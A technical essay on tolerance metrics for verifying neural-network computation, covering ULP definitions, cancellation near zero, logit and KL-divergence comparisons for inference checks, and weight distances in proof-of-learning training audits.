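The size of one ULP can also depend on the definition used. The 2008 edition of IEEE 754 does not define the term, as Michel (2013) confirmed on the standard's mailing list. *On the definition of ulp(x)* (Muller, 2005) compares the definitions in the numerical-analysis literature. They agree almost everywhere but differ near powers of two, where the spacing between representable numbers changes. In bf16, the gap is 1/256 just below 1 and 1/128 just above it.

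| Definition of ulp(x) | At x = 1 | At x = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Kahan: gap between the two finite floating-point numbers nearest x | 1/256 | 1/256 |
| Harrison: gap between the closest distinct floating-point numbers a and b with a ≤ x ≤ b | 1/256 | 1/128 |
| Goldberg: value of the last digit of the number that represents x | 1/128 | 1/128 |
| Overton: gap from x to the next larger number, for positive x | 1/128 | none, since x is not a bf16 number |

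Kahan, who coined the term in 1960, defines it so that a slightly larger error can count as fewer ULPs. Rounding 1.0019 to 1 is an error of 0.49 ULP, but rounding 1.0020 to 1 is an error of only 0.26 ULP, because the unit doubles at 1 + 1/512, or about 1.00195. Harrison's definition avoids this jump, but extending it naturally beyond the largest finite number makes the unit infinite there, so every finite number is within half a ULP of a correct answer in that range. Muller proposes using Harrison's definition up to the largest finite number and Kahan's above it.

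A verifier who counts steps between two stored bf16 numbers can ignore these differences, because the count is the same under every definition. The choice of definition can change the score by a factor of two when the reference is more precise than the format, as an fp64 calculation is.

Muller also warns against taking the unit from the approximation instead of the exact value. Suppose the correct bf16 value is 1.0078, one run returns 1.9922 and another returns 2.0156. Measured in the spacing at each returned value, the errors are 126 and 64.5 units, so the closer result, 1.9922, gets the larger error. NumPy's spacing test has this flaw because it uses the spacing at the larger of the two magnitudes. Counting steps between adjacent bf16 values gives 126 and 128, which ranks the two results correctly.

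### Why honest values near zero look wrong

Both 0.00001 and 0 can be correct results of the sum 1,000 + 0.00001 − 1,000. Neighbouring fp32 numbers just above 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 to 1,000 in fp32 gives 1,000 again:

(1,000 + 0.00001) − 1,000 = 0

(1,000 − 1,000) + 0.00001 = 0.00001

This effect is called cancellation. The large terms cancel, but their rounding error remains. That error is tiny compared with 1,000 but as large as the result.

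A standard bound makes this precise. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, a protocol for verifying neural networks across different GPUs, use it for sums inside a network. If s is the exact sum of n terms t₁, …, tₙ and ŝ is the result of adding them one after another, then

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ × (|t₁| + |t₂| + … + |tₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

Here u is the largest relative error from rounding one number, which is 2^−24 in fp32. The bound depends on the sum of the magnitudes, not the size of the result. In the example, γ is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and the magnitudes add up to about 2,000, so an honest run could be off by up to 0.00024, which is 24 times the error that occurred.

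Dividing both sides by |s| gives a bound on the relative error:

relative error ≤ γ × (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|) / |s|

If all the terms have the same sign, the fraction is 1 and the relative error stays small. In the example, the fraction is 200 million, and the bound allows a relative error of about 2,400%.

The bound is also pessimistic for long sums, since it assumes all the rounding errors are in the same direction. Yao and colleagues therefore also use a version that treats the errors as random and replaces γ with about 4u√(n − 1). This version holds with a probability of at least 99.93% and is 16 times tighter for 4,096 terms, but it still scales with the sum of the magnitudes.

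Cancellation is common in neural networks because the entries of a matrix product are sums of positive and negative terms. Badash and colleagues got 0.0020 and 0 from honest runs of the same dot product on two GPUs. The relative error between these results is 100%, and in fp16 they would be about 6,170 representable values apart.

Even a tensor with very little noise will usually contain some such entries. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 Gaussian entries with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and honest noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in every entry. The relative L2 error is only 0.1%, but about three entries will be smaller than 0.001 in magnitude, so their relative errors can easily reach 100%. The largest relative error and the largest ULP distance in a tensor therefore depend mainly on how close its smallest entries happen to be to zero.

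### Remedies near zero and their costs

Dawson suggests an absolute floor that scales with the numbers being subtracted, roughly the largest input times the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. For the sum above, the floor is 1,000 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.00012, which is enough to accept the honest difference of 0.00001. But a verifier who sees only a layer's output can't calculate this floor, because they don't know the terms that cancelled.

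Yao and colleagues compute a floor for each entry by re-running the operation and tracking the error bound alongside the values. The verifier therefore needs the inputs to every operation it checks. The theoretical bounds are also loose. In transformers, they found that actual differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds, so an edit larger than those differences could still go undetected.

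A fixed floor takes much less computation but ignores scale. PyTorch's floor of 0.00001 is too strict for the sum above, where the error in an honest computation could reach 0.00024. It is far too loose for a tensor of weight updates with magnitudes around 0.000001, because every update could be replaced by zero or have its sign reversed and still pass. NumPy's documentation gives a similar warning about `isclose`, which by default treats 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ as close.

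Some metrics instead add a constant ε to the denominator, giving |y − x| / (|x| + ε). Applying a threshold r to this score is the same as using the combined test with rtol = r and atol = rε. Xie's score, which adds one to the size of the correct entry, is the case ε = 1. The constant prevents division by zero, but if ε is very small, entries near zero still have scores almost as large as before.

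The verifier can also skip entries whose reference value is below some cutoff. This removes the false alarms but also lets an edit change a skipped entry from 0 to 50 without detection. Skipping an entry only when both values are below the cutoff prevents this, but a cutoff that is too high can still hide real changes. If the verifier sets it at 1% of the largest entry, the outlier of 1,000 puts the cutoff at 10, and the comparison skips the four sign flips in the earlier example.

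The verifier can also use the tensor's typical magnitude, such as the median of |x| over all entries. Dividing every error by the median would bring back the outlier problem, because it does not change which errors are largest. Adding the median to each denominator works better. In a tensor with median magnitude 1, the scores become

- 4 / (1,000 + 1) = 0.4% for 1,000 and 1,004
- 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 1) = 0.001% for 0.00001 and 0
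- 2 / (1 + 1) = 100% for 1 and −1

The edit now scores 250 times higher than the larger honest error, but the metric is less sensitive in channels with unusually small values. If a channel's entries are around 0.001, flipping their signs scores 0.2%, less than the honest rounding of the outlier.

A verifier can also compare exponents and mantissas separately, as TOPLOC does for the largest activations. When the exponents match, the difference between the mantissas is a small integer that counts the units in the last place between the two values. But 1,020 and 1,024 are neighbours in bf16 and have different exponents, with mantissas of 127 and 0. The test must therefore allow some exponent mismatches among honest runs. If all 128 mantissas were equally common, one in 128 single-step differences would change the exponent. The verifier must compare signs too, since 1 and −1 have the same exponent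 and mantissa.

Finally, the verifier can replace the largest score with the median or another percentile, as TAO does in its empirical thresholds. Three bad entries out of 4,096, or four sign flips, have almost no effect on a median.

### What the default tolerances are for

The defaults in PyTorch and NumPy differ widely, even between functions that use the same formula.

| Function | rtol | atol |
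|---|---|---|
| PyTorch assert_close, bf16 | 0.016 | 10⁻⁵ |
| PyTorch assert_close, fp16 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ |
| PyTorch assert_close, fp32 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| PyTorch assert_close, fp64 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| NumPy isclose | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| NumPy assert_allclose | 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

With its default tolerances, NumPy's isclose treats 10⁻¹⁴ as close to a reference of zero, but assert_allclose does not, because its default atol is zero.

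PyTorch's developers copied the tolerances from the library's internal test suite, according to a comment in the source code. drisspg (2025), a PyTorch user, tried to derive them from rounding theory but found no good explanation for the exact values except "vibes". The bf16 rtol is 4.1 times the largest relative error from rounding a single number. For fp32 the factor is 21.8, and for fp64 it is about 900 million.

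Such tolerances can work well when a developer is checking a new kernel for bugs. Many bugs produce errors far larger than rounding error, a false alarm takes up some of the developer's time, and no one is trying to stay just below the limit. Even for ordinary programs, Virtanen (2014), in *`allclose` vs `assert_allclose`*, called using the defaults of NumPy's `allclose` outside tests "a sign of sloppiness", because both tolerances are large and a nonzero `atol` depends on the scale of the data.

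The combined test also depends on which value is the reference. For example, 1,000 and 984 differ by 16. With PyTorch's bf16 defaults, the pair passes if 1,000 is the reference, because the limit is 16.00001, but fails if 984 is the reference, because the limit is then 15.74401. PyTorch and NumPy both take the second argument as the reference.

A verifier should use their own value as the reference, because otherwise the provider's number helps set the limit it must meet. The effect is small at a tolerance of 1.6% but grows with the tolerance. With an rtol of 50%, a provider could report up to twice the correct number and pass if its own value were the reference, but only 1.5 times if the verifier's value were used. Dawson's relative test divides by the larger of the two magnitudes, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter, but a provider can still raise the limit by reporting a larger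 number.

For re-execution, the bf16 defaults can be both too strict and too loose. If every entry passes and the entries are well above the absolute floor, the relative L2 error of the whole tensor cannot be much above 1.6%. Many of the honest shifts of 1–5% that Cankaya measured after a CUDA update would therefore fail. But a provider who multiplied every activation by 1.015 would pass, because the test checks each entry separately and does not detect that they are all off by the same proportion.

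## What the softmax shows about comparing logits and tokens

The metrics so far treat every entry of a tensor alike. Logits need more care because they matter only through the probabilities and tokens they produce. For a token v with logit z_v, the softmax at temperature T gives the probability

p_v = exp(z_v / T) / (sum of exp(z_u / T) over all tokens u)

Most inference engines draw a token with these probabilities by adding a random number, multiplied by T, to each logit and choosing the token with the largest sum, as Karvonen and colleagues describe.

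### Constant shifts, temperature and rare tokens

Suppose a model has five tokens, A to E, with logits 24, 20, 19, 18 and 17. At temperature 1, A has a probability of 97.2%. Subtracting 20 from every logit gives 4, 0, −1, −2 and −3. This divides every exponential in the softmax formula by the same factor, which cancels, so all five probabilities stay the same. However, the relative L2 error between the two logit vectors is 101%, and their cosine similarity is −0.04. A verifier could get a misleading mismatch like this by comparing raw logits with a provider's log-probabilities, which are the logits minus a constant.

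Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, make the same point about the mean squared error of the logits. Adding c to every logit gives an error of c² but changes no probability. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, suggest measuring the span of the error, its largest entry minus its smallest, which is zero for a constant shift.

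Temperature causes the opposite problem. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 divides every logit by 1.1 before sampling. This doesn't change the cosine similarity or any token's rank, but it lowers A's probability to 95.9%, so the sampler picks some other token about 49% more often. The relative L2 error is 9.1% if the provider reports the divided logits, but zero if it reports the raw ones.

Norms also count every token in the vocabulary equally, although the model almost never samples most of them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan et al., 2026) compared bf16 and fp16 runs of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and measured an L2 difference of 4.63 between the logits, or about 0.026 per token. If an edit also lowered the most likely token's logit by 2, the norm would rise to only about √(4.63² + 2²) = 5.04. Adding 2 to the logits of 1,000 tokens that each have a probability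 of one in a billion would give a norm of 63 and have almost no effect on the output.

### Metrics for tokens and probabilities

Several metrics compare the tokens or the probabilities instead. Let p be the reference probabilities and q those of the other run.

- Top-1 agreement is the share of positions in the text where both runs give the highest logit to the same token.
- Top-k agreement is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that the two runs have in common. A stricter version requires all k to match.
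- Rank agreement is the share of positions where the k highest-ranked tokens also appear in the same order.
- KL divergence is the sum of p_v × log(p_v / q_v) over all tokens. It is zero if the probabilities are identical.
- The cross-entropy of the claimed token is −log p_t, where t is the token that the provider reported and p comes from the verifier's model.

The first three don't account for how far apart the logits are. KL divergence does, but it normally requires logits for the full vocabulary at every position. For 128 responses of 1,024 tokens each, Fuadi and colleagues had to move about 13 GB of logits between machines. Wu and Xu describe an estimate that needs only two probabilities per sampled token. If w is the reference probability of a token divided by the provider's probability, the average of w × log w over the tokens that the provider sampled converges to the KL divergence.

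KL divergence is infinite if q is zero for any token that has nonzero probability under p. This happens when a provider reports probabilities after filtering out unlikely tokens, so both sides should compute the probabilities before filtering.

### When the top token can change

Let A be the token with the highest logit and B any other token, with errors e_A and e_B in the second run. B overtakes A exactly when z_B + e_B > z_A + e_A, or

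e_B − e_A > z_A − z_B

If no logit error is larger than m, the gap between the logits of tokens A and B can shrink by at most 2m, which happens when A's logit falls by m and B's rises by m. The top token therefore cannot change if the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is more than twice the largest logit error.

This guarantee is usually too cautious. Wu and Xu compared two implementations of attention in bf16 and found that the largest logit error in each prompt averaged 2.08. With an error that large, the guarantee covers only margins above about 4.2, yet the top token changed on just 8% of prompts. Du and colleagues point out that the largest error rarely falls on one of the top two tokens, and they use the typical error of 0.026 instead. The difference between two independent errors of that size is typically √2 × 0.026, or about 0.037, so most changes in the top token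 should occur at small margins.

Observed flips are consistent with this. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) ran a small Qwen model in bf16 with padding, in batches and with several tokens per pass. In all 296 outputs that differed from the reference, the first difference came at a margin of 0.375 or less, and only about 11% of all positions had margins that small. For that model, a mismatch would be strong evidence of an edit at a margin of 3 but almost no evidence at 0.1.

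The factor of two applies to errors in single logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how much batching changed the margin itself. The 99.9th percentile of the change was 0.375 in bf16, 0.047 in fp16 and 0.000055 in fp32. They doubled this percentile to get a safe margin, but a change in the margin already includes the movement of both logits, so the doubling only adds extra allowance.

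When the margin is zero, the software's tie-breaking rule determines the top token, so two engines with different rules could produce different top tokens from identical logits. Exact ties are common in bf16, where logits between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart. Du and colleagues compared bf16 and fp16 outputs and found an exact tie at the first differing token in 30 of the 59 prompts where the outputs diverged.

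### What KL divergence measures

Let δ_v be the change in token v's logit, and let E and Var be the mean and variance over tokens, weighted by the reference probabilities p. At temperature 1, the new probabilities are

q_v = p_v × exp(δ_v) / E[exp(δ)]

so log(p_v / q_v) = log E[exp(δ)] − δ_v. Averaging this over tokens gives

KL = log E[exp(δ)] − E[δ]

For small changes, log E[exp(δ)] is about E[δ] + Var(δ)/2. The means cancel, which leaves

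KL ≈ Var(δ) / 2

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives the same approximation in matrix form, and *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) proves that the matrix expression equals this variance.

KL divergence therefore behaves like a squared L2 error that weights each token by its probability and ignores any constant shift. The 1,000 rare tokens that gave a norm of 63 add only about 0.000004 to the KL divergence. Wu and Xu also prove an upper limit for changes of any size. At temperature 1, KL divergence is at most one eighth of the squared span, and so at most half the square of the largest logit error.

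Mean squared logit error and KL divergence can move in opposite directions. Fuadi and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an AMD GPU and compared it with a bf16 run on an NVIDIA GPU. Switching the AMD run from bf16 to fp16 raised the mean squared logit error by 10% but lowered the KL divergence by 31%. Coarser rounding of the reference logits can cause part of such a difference. For another model, KL divergence improved slightly, but it got worse when they rounded both sets of logits to bf16.

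### A near tie and a confident token

The example below compares honest noise at a near tie with changes at a position where the model is confident.

At the near tie, the five logits are 20.125, 20, 17, 16.5 and 16, so A has a probability of 50.8% and B has 44.8%. Honest noise lowers A by one bf16 step (0.125) and raises B by one step. The margin of 0.125 is less than twice the largest error, so the top token can change, and here it changes from A to B.

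The other three columns start from the earlier logits of 24, 20, 19, 18 and 17. The edit lowers A's logit from 24 to 22, which reduces its probability from 97.2% to 82.6%.

| Metric | Honest noise at the near tie | Edit to the confident token | All logits shifted by −20 | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative L2 error | 0.44% | 4.5% | 101% | 9.1% |
| Cosine distance | 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.04 | 0 |
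| Same top token | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Same top two, in any order | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same order of all five | no | yes | yes | yes |
| KL divergence | 0.0075 | 0.107 | 0 | 0.0027 |

In the first two columns, top-1 agreement wrongly flags the honest run and passes the edit, even though the edit's KL divergence is 14 times that of the honest noise. The variance formula gives 0.0074 for the honest noise, very close to the exact value, but its 0.054 for the edit is too low because a change of 2 is too large for the approximation.

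KL divergence can miss logit edits at positions where the model is very confident. If A's probability were 99.99%, lowering its logit by 2 would give a KL divergence of only 0.0004, well below the honest noise at the near tie. The temperature change also gives a lower KL divergence than that noise. A threshold on single positions would therefore fail, so the verifier has to average over many positions, most of which are not near ties. An L2 norm restricted to the most likely tokens could still detect the edit at 99.99%.

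KL divergence also doesn't measure how much worse the edited model is. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) found no correlation between KL and benchmark scores among the 17 quantized versions of a Qwen model that were closest to the original. KL tracked how often a version and the original differed in which questions they answered correctly, and such differences can be improvements. This limitation matters to a customer choosing a model, but much less to a verifier, because an undeclared quantization breaks the specification whatever its effect on the scores.

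### Why top-k lists disagree so often

The top-k set changes when the tokens ranked k and k + 1 swap, while the ordered top-k list changes when any two neighbours among the first k + 1 tokens swap. Lower-ranked tokens tend to have closer logits, so even small errors can reorder them.

As a rough model, if the logits were independent draws from a distribution with an exponential tail, the average gap between the kth and (k + 1)th largest logits would be 1/k of the average gap between the top two. Small noise would then be about five times as likely to change the top-5 set as the top token, and about 15 times (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) as likely to change the ordered top-5 list.

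In real models the effect can be much larger. When Fuadi and colleagues ran the OLMoE model on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, the top token differed at 0.15% of positions, the top-5 set at 14.9% (about 100 times as often) and the ordered top-5 list at 30.4% (about 200 times as often). This is likely because a trained model often scores one token far above a large group of unlikely ones.

Counting shared tokens reduces the problem, since a swap at fifth place lowers top-5 agreement at that position to 80% rather than zero. The swapped tokens may still be too unlikely to matter. A verifier can ignore swaps where the gap between the tokens is within the noise seen between honest runs, or compare the two runs' log-probabilities for the reference's top k tokens, whether or not the other run's top k includes them.

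### What the claimed token can show

Cross-entropy accounts for the size of a mismatch. At the near tie, an honest greedy provider might report B, which has a cross-entropy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for A. The difference equals the margin of 0.125. At the confident position, reporting B would give 4.03 instead of 0.03. *DV-Lens* (2026) proves that honest noise in the verifier's own logits changes a token's cross-entropy by at most twice the largest logit error.

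Unlike a comparison of raw logits, cross-entropy can detect a change in temperature. If the provider samples correctly at the confident position, the cross-entropy of its tokens averages 0.153. At temperature 1.1, the average rises to 0.216. But individual values have a standard deviation of 0.75, so the verifier would need about 1,260 tokens from such positions for the rise to equal three standard errors. Token-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, removes most of this randomness by having the provider and verifier use the same seed.

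The verifier must also adjust for the text, because expected cross-entropy varies by position even with an honest provider. It is 0.89 at the near tie, almost six times as high as at the confident position. The verifier can calculate this expected value from its own logits and subtract it from the measured score. Scores well below the expected value are suspicious too, because a provider that lowers the temperature or always picks the most likely token will have a low cross-entropy.

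### Why verifiers score a fixed sequence

In ordinary generation, each token becomes part of the input for the next. If one token differs between two runs, the runs continue from different texts, and their later logits are no longer comparable. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023), a study of compressed models, proposed recording the position of the first difference, which depends only on the output up to that point.

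The share of responses that match exactly depends mostly on their length. If each token independently flips with probability f, two responses of n tokens match completely with probability (1 − f)^n. For OLMoE, with f = 0.15% and n = 1,024, this is about 21%. Fuadi and colleagues observed 34%, perhaps because the flips were concentrated in some of the responses. Jais 8B's top token differed at 1.2% of positions, about eight times as often as OLMoE's, but its responses averaged only 12.5 tokens and 93.5% of them matched.

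Verifiers avoid this problem by feeding the prompt and the provider's whole answer through their own model. Their model then predicts each token from the same preceding text as the provider's did, so an early flip does not affect later comparisons. This method, called teacher forcing, is also faster than generating the answer again. Karvonen and colleagues note that processing known text in parallel often has three to five times the throughput of generating it token by token.

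Even with a fixed sequence, top-1 agreement can fail to reveal an edit. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model quantized to an average of 5.7 bits per weight agreed with the original on 98.1% of 6,531 tokens. The honest NVIDIA and AMD runs of Jais agreed on 98.8%. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that careful quantization could be hard to distinguish from honest noise using top-1 agreement.

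Parallel processing adds some of its own noise because it changes the shapes of the matrix products. Khan and R compared passes over several tokens with passes over one token on the same GPU, and the logits did not match bit for bit at any of 2,459 positions. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching noise was about equally large in both modes for one model, with a 99.9th percentile of 0.25. The verifier should still set thresholds by scoring honest answers in the same parallel mode it will use for checks.

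Matching activations or logits on a fixed sequence also does not prove where the text came from. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could produce arbitrary text, run the correct model over it and report activations that pass perfectly. A provider could do the same with logits. To detect this, the verifier has to check whether the model would plausibly have chosen those tokens, using cross-entropy or an agreed sampling seed.

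## Weights compared in re-run training

Training updates a model's weights many thousands of times. For each update, the software takes a small batch of data, computes the gradient (how the model's error on that batch changes with each weight) and moves every weight a little to reduce the error. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so rounding differences can build up. Badash and colleagues warn that small discrepancies can accumulate over a training run until the original and re-run weights differ.

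Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the design that later work on comparing weights builds on or criticises. They wanted model owners to be able to prove that they had trained a stolen model, and companies that distribute training among outside workers to be able to check the results. The trainer keeps a record with four parts:

- the weights after every k steps, called checkpoints
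- the list of data used in each batch
- hashes of that data
- settings such as the learning rate, which scales the updates

The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the same batches and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the trainer's next checkpoint. The interval passes if the distance is at most a threshold δ. To save work, the verifier re-runs only the intervals with the largest changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data). The verifier also tests whether the first checkpoint looks like a random starting point.

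Restarting from the trainer's checkpoints keeps noise from accumulating. Jia and colleagues model a step as

W_next = W − ηg + z

where W is the vector of weights, η the learning rate, g the gradient and z the honest noise. If the noise in each step is independent, the entropy of the training process, a measure of how many paths it could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of possible paths then grows exponentially.

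### Four metrics on two image classifiers

The experiments used two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each trained for 200 epochs with a batch size of 128. With 390 steps per epoch, a full run had 78,000 steps.

To put the metrics on a common scale, Jia and colleagues divided each by a reference distance, the average distance between two models trained independently with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batches. A normalised error of 1 therefore means that the re-run is as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The reference distances were:

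| Metric | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 27,205 | 189,093 |
| L2 | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Largest difference | 2.68 | 0.898 |
| Cosine distance | 0.830 | 0.847 |

The larger network has a reference distance seven times as high in L1 but lower in L2.

The next table gives the largest normalised error over a run, for re-runs of a single step (k = 1) and of the whole training process (k = 78,000). The re-runs used the original starting weights and batches. Those in the columns marked "deterministic" also used PyTorch's settings for reproducible operations.

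| Metric | ResNet-20, one step | ResNet-20, whole run | ResNet-20, whole run, deterministic | ResNet-50, one step | ResNet-50, whole run | ResNet-50, whole run, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.002 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| L2 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| Largest difference | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 | 0.004 | 0.532 | 0.510 |
| Cosine distance | 0.0 | 0.914 | 0.460 | 0.0 | 0.383 | 0.384 |

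After one step, the honest re-run was hundreds of times closer to the original than an unrelated model was. After the whole run, the honest ResNet-20 was almost as far away as an unrelated model by three of the four metrics, so a verifier would have learned very little by comparing only the final weights. For intervals between one step and the whole run, the error depended on k, but with one checkpoint per epoch it was still well below the whole-run error. The learning rate had little effect on the error over 12-step intervals until it reached 1, when the error jumped.

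The deterministic settings reduced the error for ResNet-20 but not for ResNet-50, probably because they did not cover the main source of randomness in the larger network. Some of this noise now looks avoidable. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) repeatedly got identical results when they trained ResNet-50 on one type of GPU with a later version of PyTorch, although different GPU types still produced different models.

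Cosine distance left the widest gap between a one-step re-run and an unrelated model, since the re-run's normalised cosine error rounds to zero for both networks. Much of this advantage comes from squaring, because the normalised cosine error is the square of the normalised L2 error when the weight vectors have equal length. This relation fits the whole run of ResNet-20, where squaring the L2 error of 0.955 gives 0.912 and the measured cosine error is 0.914, but not ResNet-50, where squaring 0.815 gives 0.66 and the measured cosine error is 0.383.

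Squaring also affects the threshold. According to cleverhans' blog post about the method, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), δ is in practice two orders of magnitude below the reference distance, or 0.01 after normalisation. This allows an error of 1% of the reference distance when the metric is L2, but an L2 error of about 10% when it is cosine distance.

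### What the reference distance does not test

An unrelated model is the easiest kind of substitute to detect. A trainer who skips a step, uses the wrong batch or alters a few examples still starts from the correct checkpoint, so the weights are off by roughly the size of one update. Honest noise can be far smaller than the distance to an unrelated model without being smaller than the error from one of these edits. Small edits can still matter. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPEN-1B* that proof-of-learning could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger, because a few data points are enough to create one.

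In one test, Jia and colleagues used a record that joined two separate training histories. The jump at the join was about as large as the reference distance, so this test did not show how the check handles small edits either.

In another experiment, the team worked backwards from trained models to try to reconstruct the preceding 50 steps, which took far more computation than training. The one-step errors for ResNet-50 compare as follows.

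| Metric | Honest re-run | Reconstructed record | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 2.5 |
| L2 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 8 |
| Largest difference | 0.004 | 0.073 | 18 |
| Cosine distance | 0.0 | 0.0 | unknown |

The largest difference is the best metric here, although on the same network it had the smallest gap to the reference distance. For ResNet-20 its ratio was about 180, compared with about 50 for L2. The errors in the reconstructed records were probably concentrated in relatively few weights, which would raise the maximum more than the sum. With the threshold of 0.01, the ResNet-50 reconstruction would fail on L2 and the largest difference but pass on L1 and cosine distance. The ratios are rough because the honest errors are tiny and vary a lot (0.004 ± 0.004 for the largest difference). Still, they show that the metric with the widest gap to an unrelated model need not be the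 best at detecting a false record.

### Dividing by the update

Distances between weights can also make a serious error look negligible. Suppose the weights have a norm of 100, a correct update has a norm of 0.1 and is perpendicular to them, and the noise between honest runs has a norm of 0.001. One dishonest trainer skips the update. Another computes an update from the wrong batch, and it has the right size but is perpendicular to the correct update.

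The last row of the table uses the update-normalised error:

‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W′ − W_start‖

W_start is the checkpoint both sides start from, W′ is the verifier's result, and W is the trainer's next checkpoint. The denominator is the length of the verifier's update, from W_start to W′.

| Metric | Honest noise | Skipped update | Wrong batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the error | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
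| Relative L2 error | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Cosine distance | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Update-normalised error | 1% | 100% | 141% |

The trainer did no work in this step, but the relative error is only 0.1% and the cosine similarity is 0.9999995 because the weights from earlier training dominate both vectors. The update-normalised error is 100%, which shows that the update is missing.

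The thresholds suggested for proof-of-learning can be too loose here. In the ResNet experiments, the L2 reference distance was about 1.3 times the norm of the trained weights, assuming the two independent models had equal norms. A threshold of one hundredth of that distance would be about 1.3 in this example, or 13 times the size of the update. Jia and colleagues also suggest setting δ to the average of a few gradient updates, which would be about 0.1 in this example, the same as the error from skipping one update.

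Dividing by the update helps when one threshold has to cover many steps, because the learning rate usually falls during training. If it falls 100-fold, the update might shrink to 0.001 and the noise to 0.00001. A fixed L2 threshold of 0.01 would catch a skipped update early in training but accept every skipped update late in training. A threshold of 10% of the update would catch both. For a single step, dividing by the update doesn't separate a skipped update from noise any better, since the skipped update scores 100 times as high as the noise in all three rows based on L2.

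This assumes that the noise shrinks with the learning rate, which is true of rounding errors in the gradient but not in the stored weights. Jia and colleagues halved their storage by saving checkpoints in fp16 instead of fp32 and described the resulting error as minimal, which it is relative to the weights. In the example, however, rounding the weights to fp16 would move them by about 0.02, a fifth of the early update and 20 times the late one. Rounding to bf16 would move them by about 0.15, more than even the early update. A verifier who uses the update-normalised error therefore needs full-precision checkpoints.

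Long intervals also weaken the test. Over 100 steps with mutually perpendicular updates of 0.1, the weights move by 0.1 × √100 = 1. If the noise in each step is independent, it also grows by a factor of 10, to 0.01. Skipping one of the 100 updates causes an error of 0.1, so the edit scores 10% and the noise scores 1%. The separation falls from 100 to 10. Shorter intervals avoid this loss but require more checkpoints.

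### How Adam can magnify noise

The noise model in proof-of-learning adds an independent error to each step, whatever the gradient. This is a poor fit for Adam, an optimiser that developers commonly use to train language models. Adam moves each weight by

η × m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients steps of about the same size as weights with large ones. Donaghy and colleagues note that in AdamW, a common variant, the learning rate mainly determines the size of an update and the scale of the gradient has little influence.

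On the first step, after a standard correction for the averages starting at zero, m equals the gradient g and √v equals |g|, so the weight moves by η × g / (|g| + ε). Suppose the exact gradient for a weight is zero, but rounding gives 10⁻⁷ in one run and −10⁻⁷ in the other. Adam moves the weight by 0.91η in opposite directions in the two runs, so the results differ by 1.8η. With plain gradient descent they would differ by only 2 × 10⁻⁷η, about 9 million times less. The same noise on a gradient of 0.01 would have almost no effect on Adam's step, because both runs would move the weight by very nearly η.

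If 1% of the weights have gradients whose sign can differ between the two runs, and the sign does differ for half of these, the update-normalised error is about √(0.005 × 2²), or 14%. A threshold of 10% would reject this honest run. Even if only one weight were affected, the largest elementwise error would be as large as if the trainer had reversed the sign of the entire step.

The effect is usually weaker later in training, because noise that keeps changing sign partly cancels in m, and a weight that recently had larger gradients still has a larger v. Donaghy and colleagues observed a related problem within a single run. Small but consistent gradients kept changing the scale used to round weights to 8-bit integers, and after about 2,000 steps the gradients grew out of control. This shows that Adam can turn small gradients into large changes, but it doesn't measure how far two honest runs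 would drift apart.

A verifier can reduce the problem by comparing gradients before Adam normalises them, if the trainer has recorded them. Ignoring weights whose gradients are below the noise level also helps, but edits to those weights then go undetected. Either way, the checkpoint must include m and v, since the verifier cannot repeat the next step without them.

### Controlling the rounding

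Later work found that trainers can meet such thresholds without training honestly. Changing the metric does not remove the problem, because a threshold on any metric must allow for noise between honest runs. Srivastava and colleagues cite the later work as a reason to abandon weight distances, and instead make the auditor's re-run produce exactly the same weights, so that the threshold can be zero.

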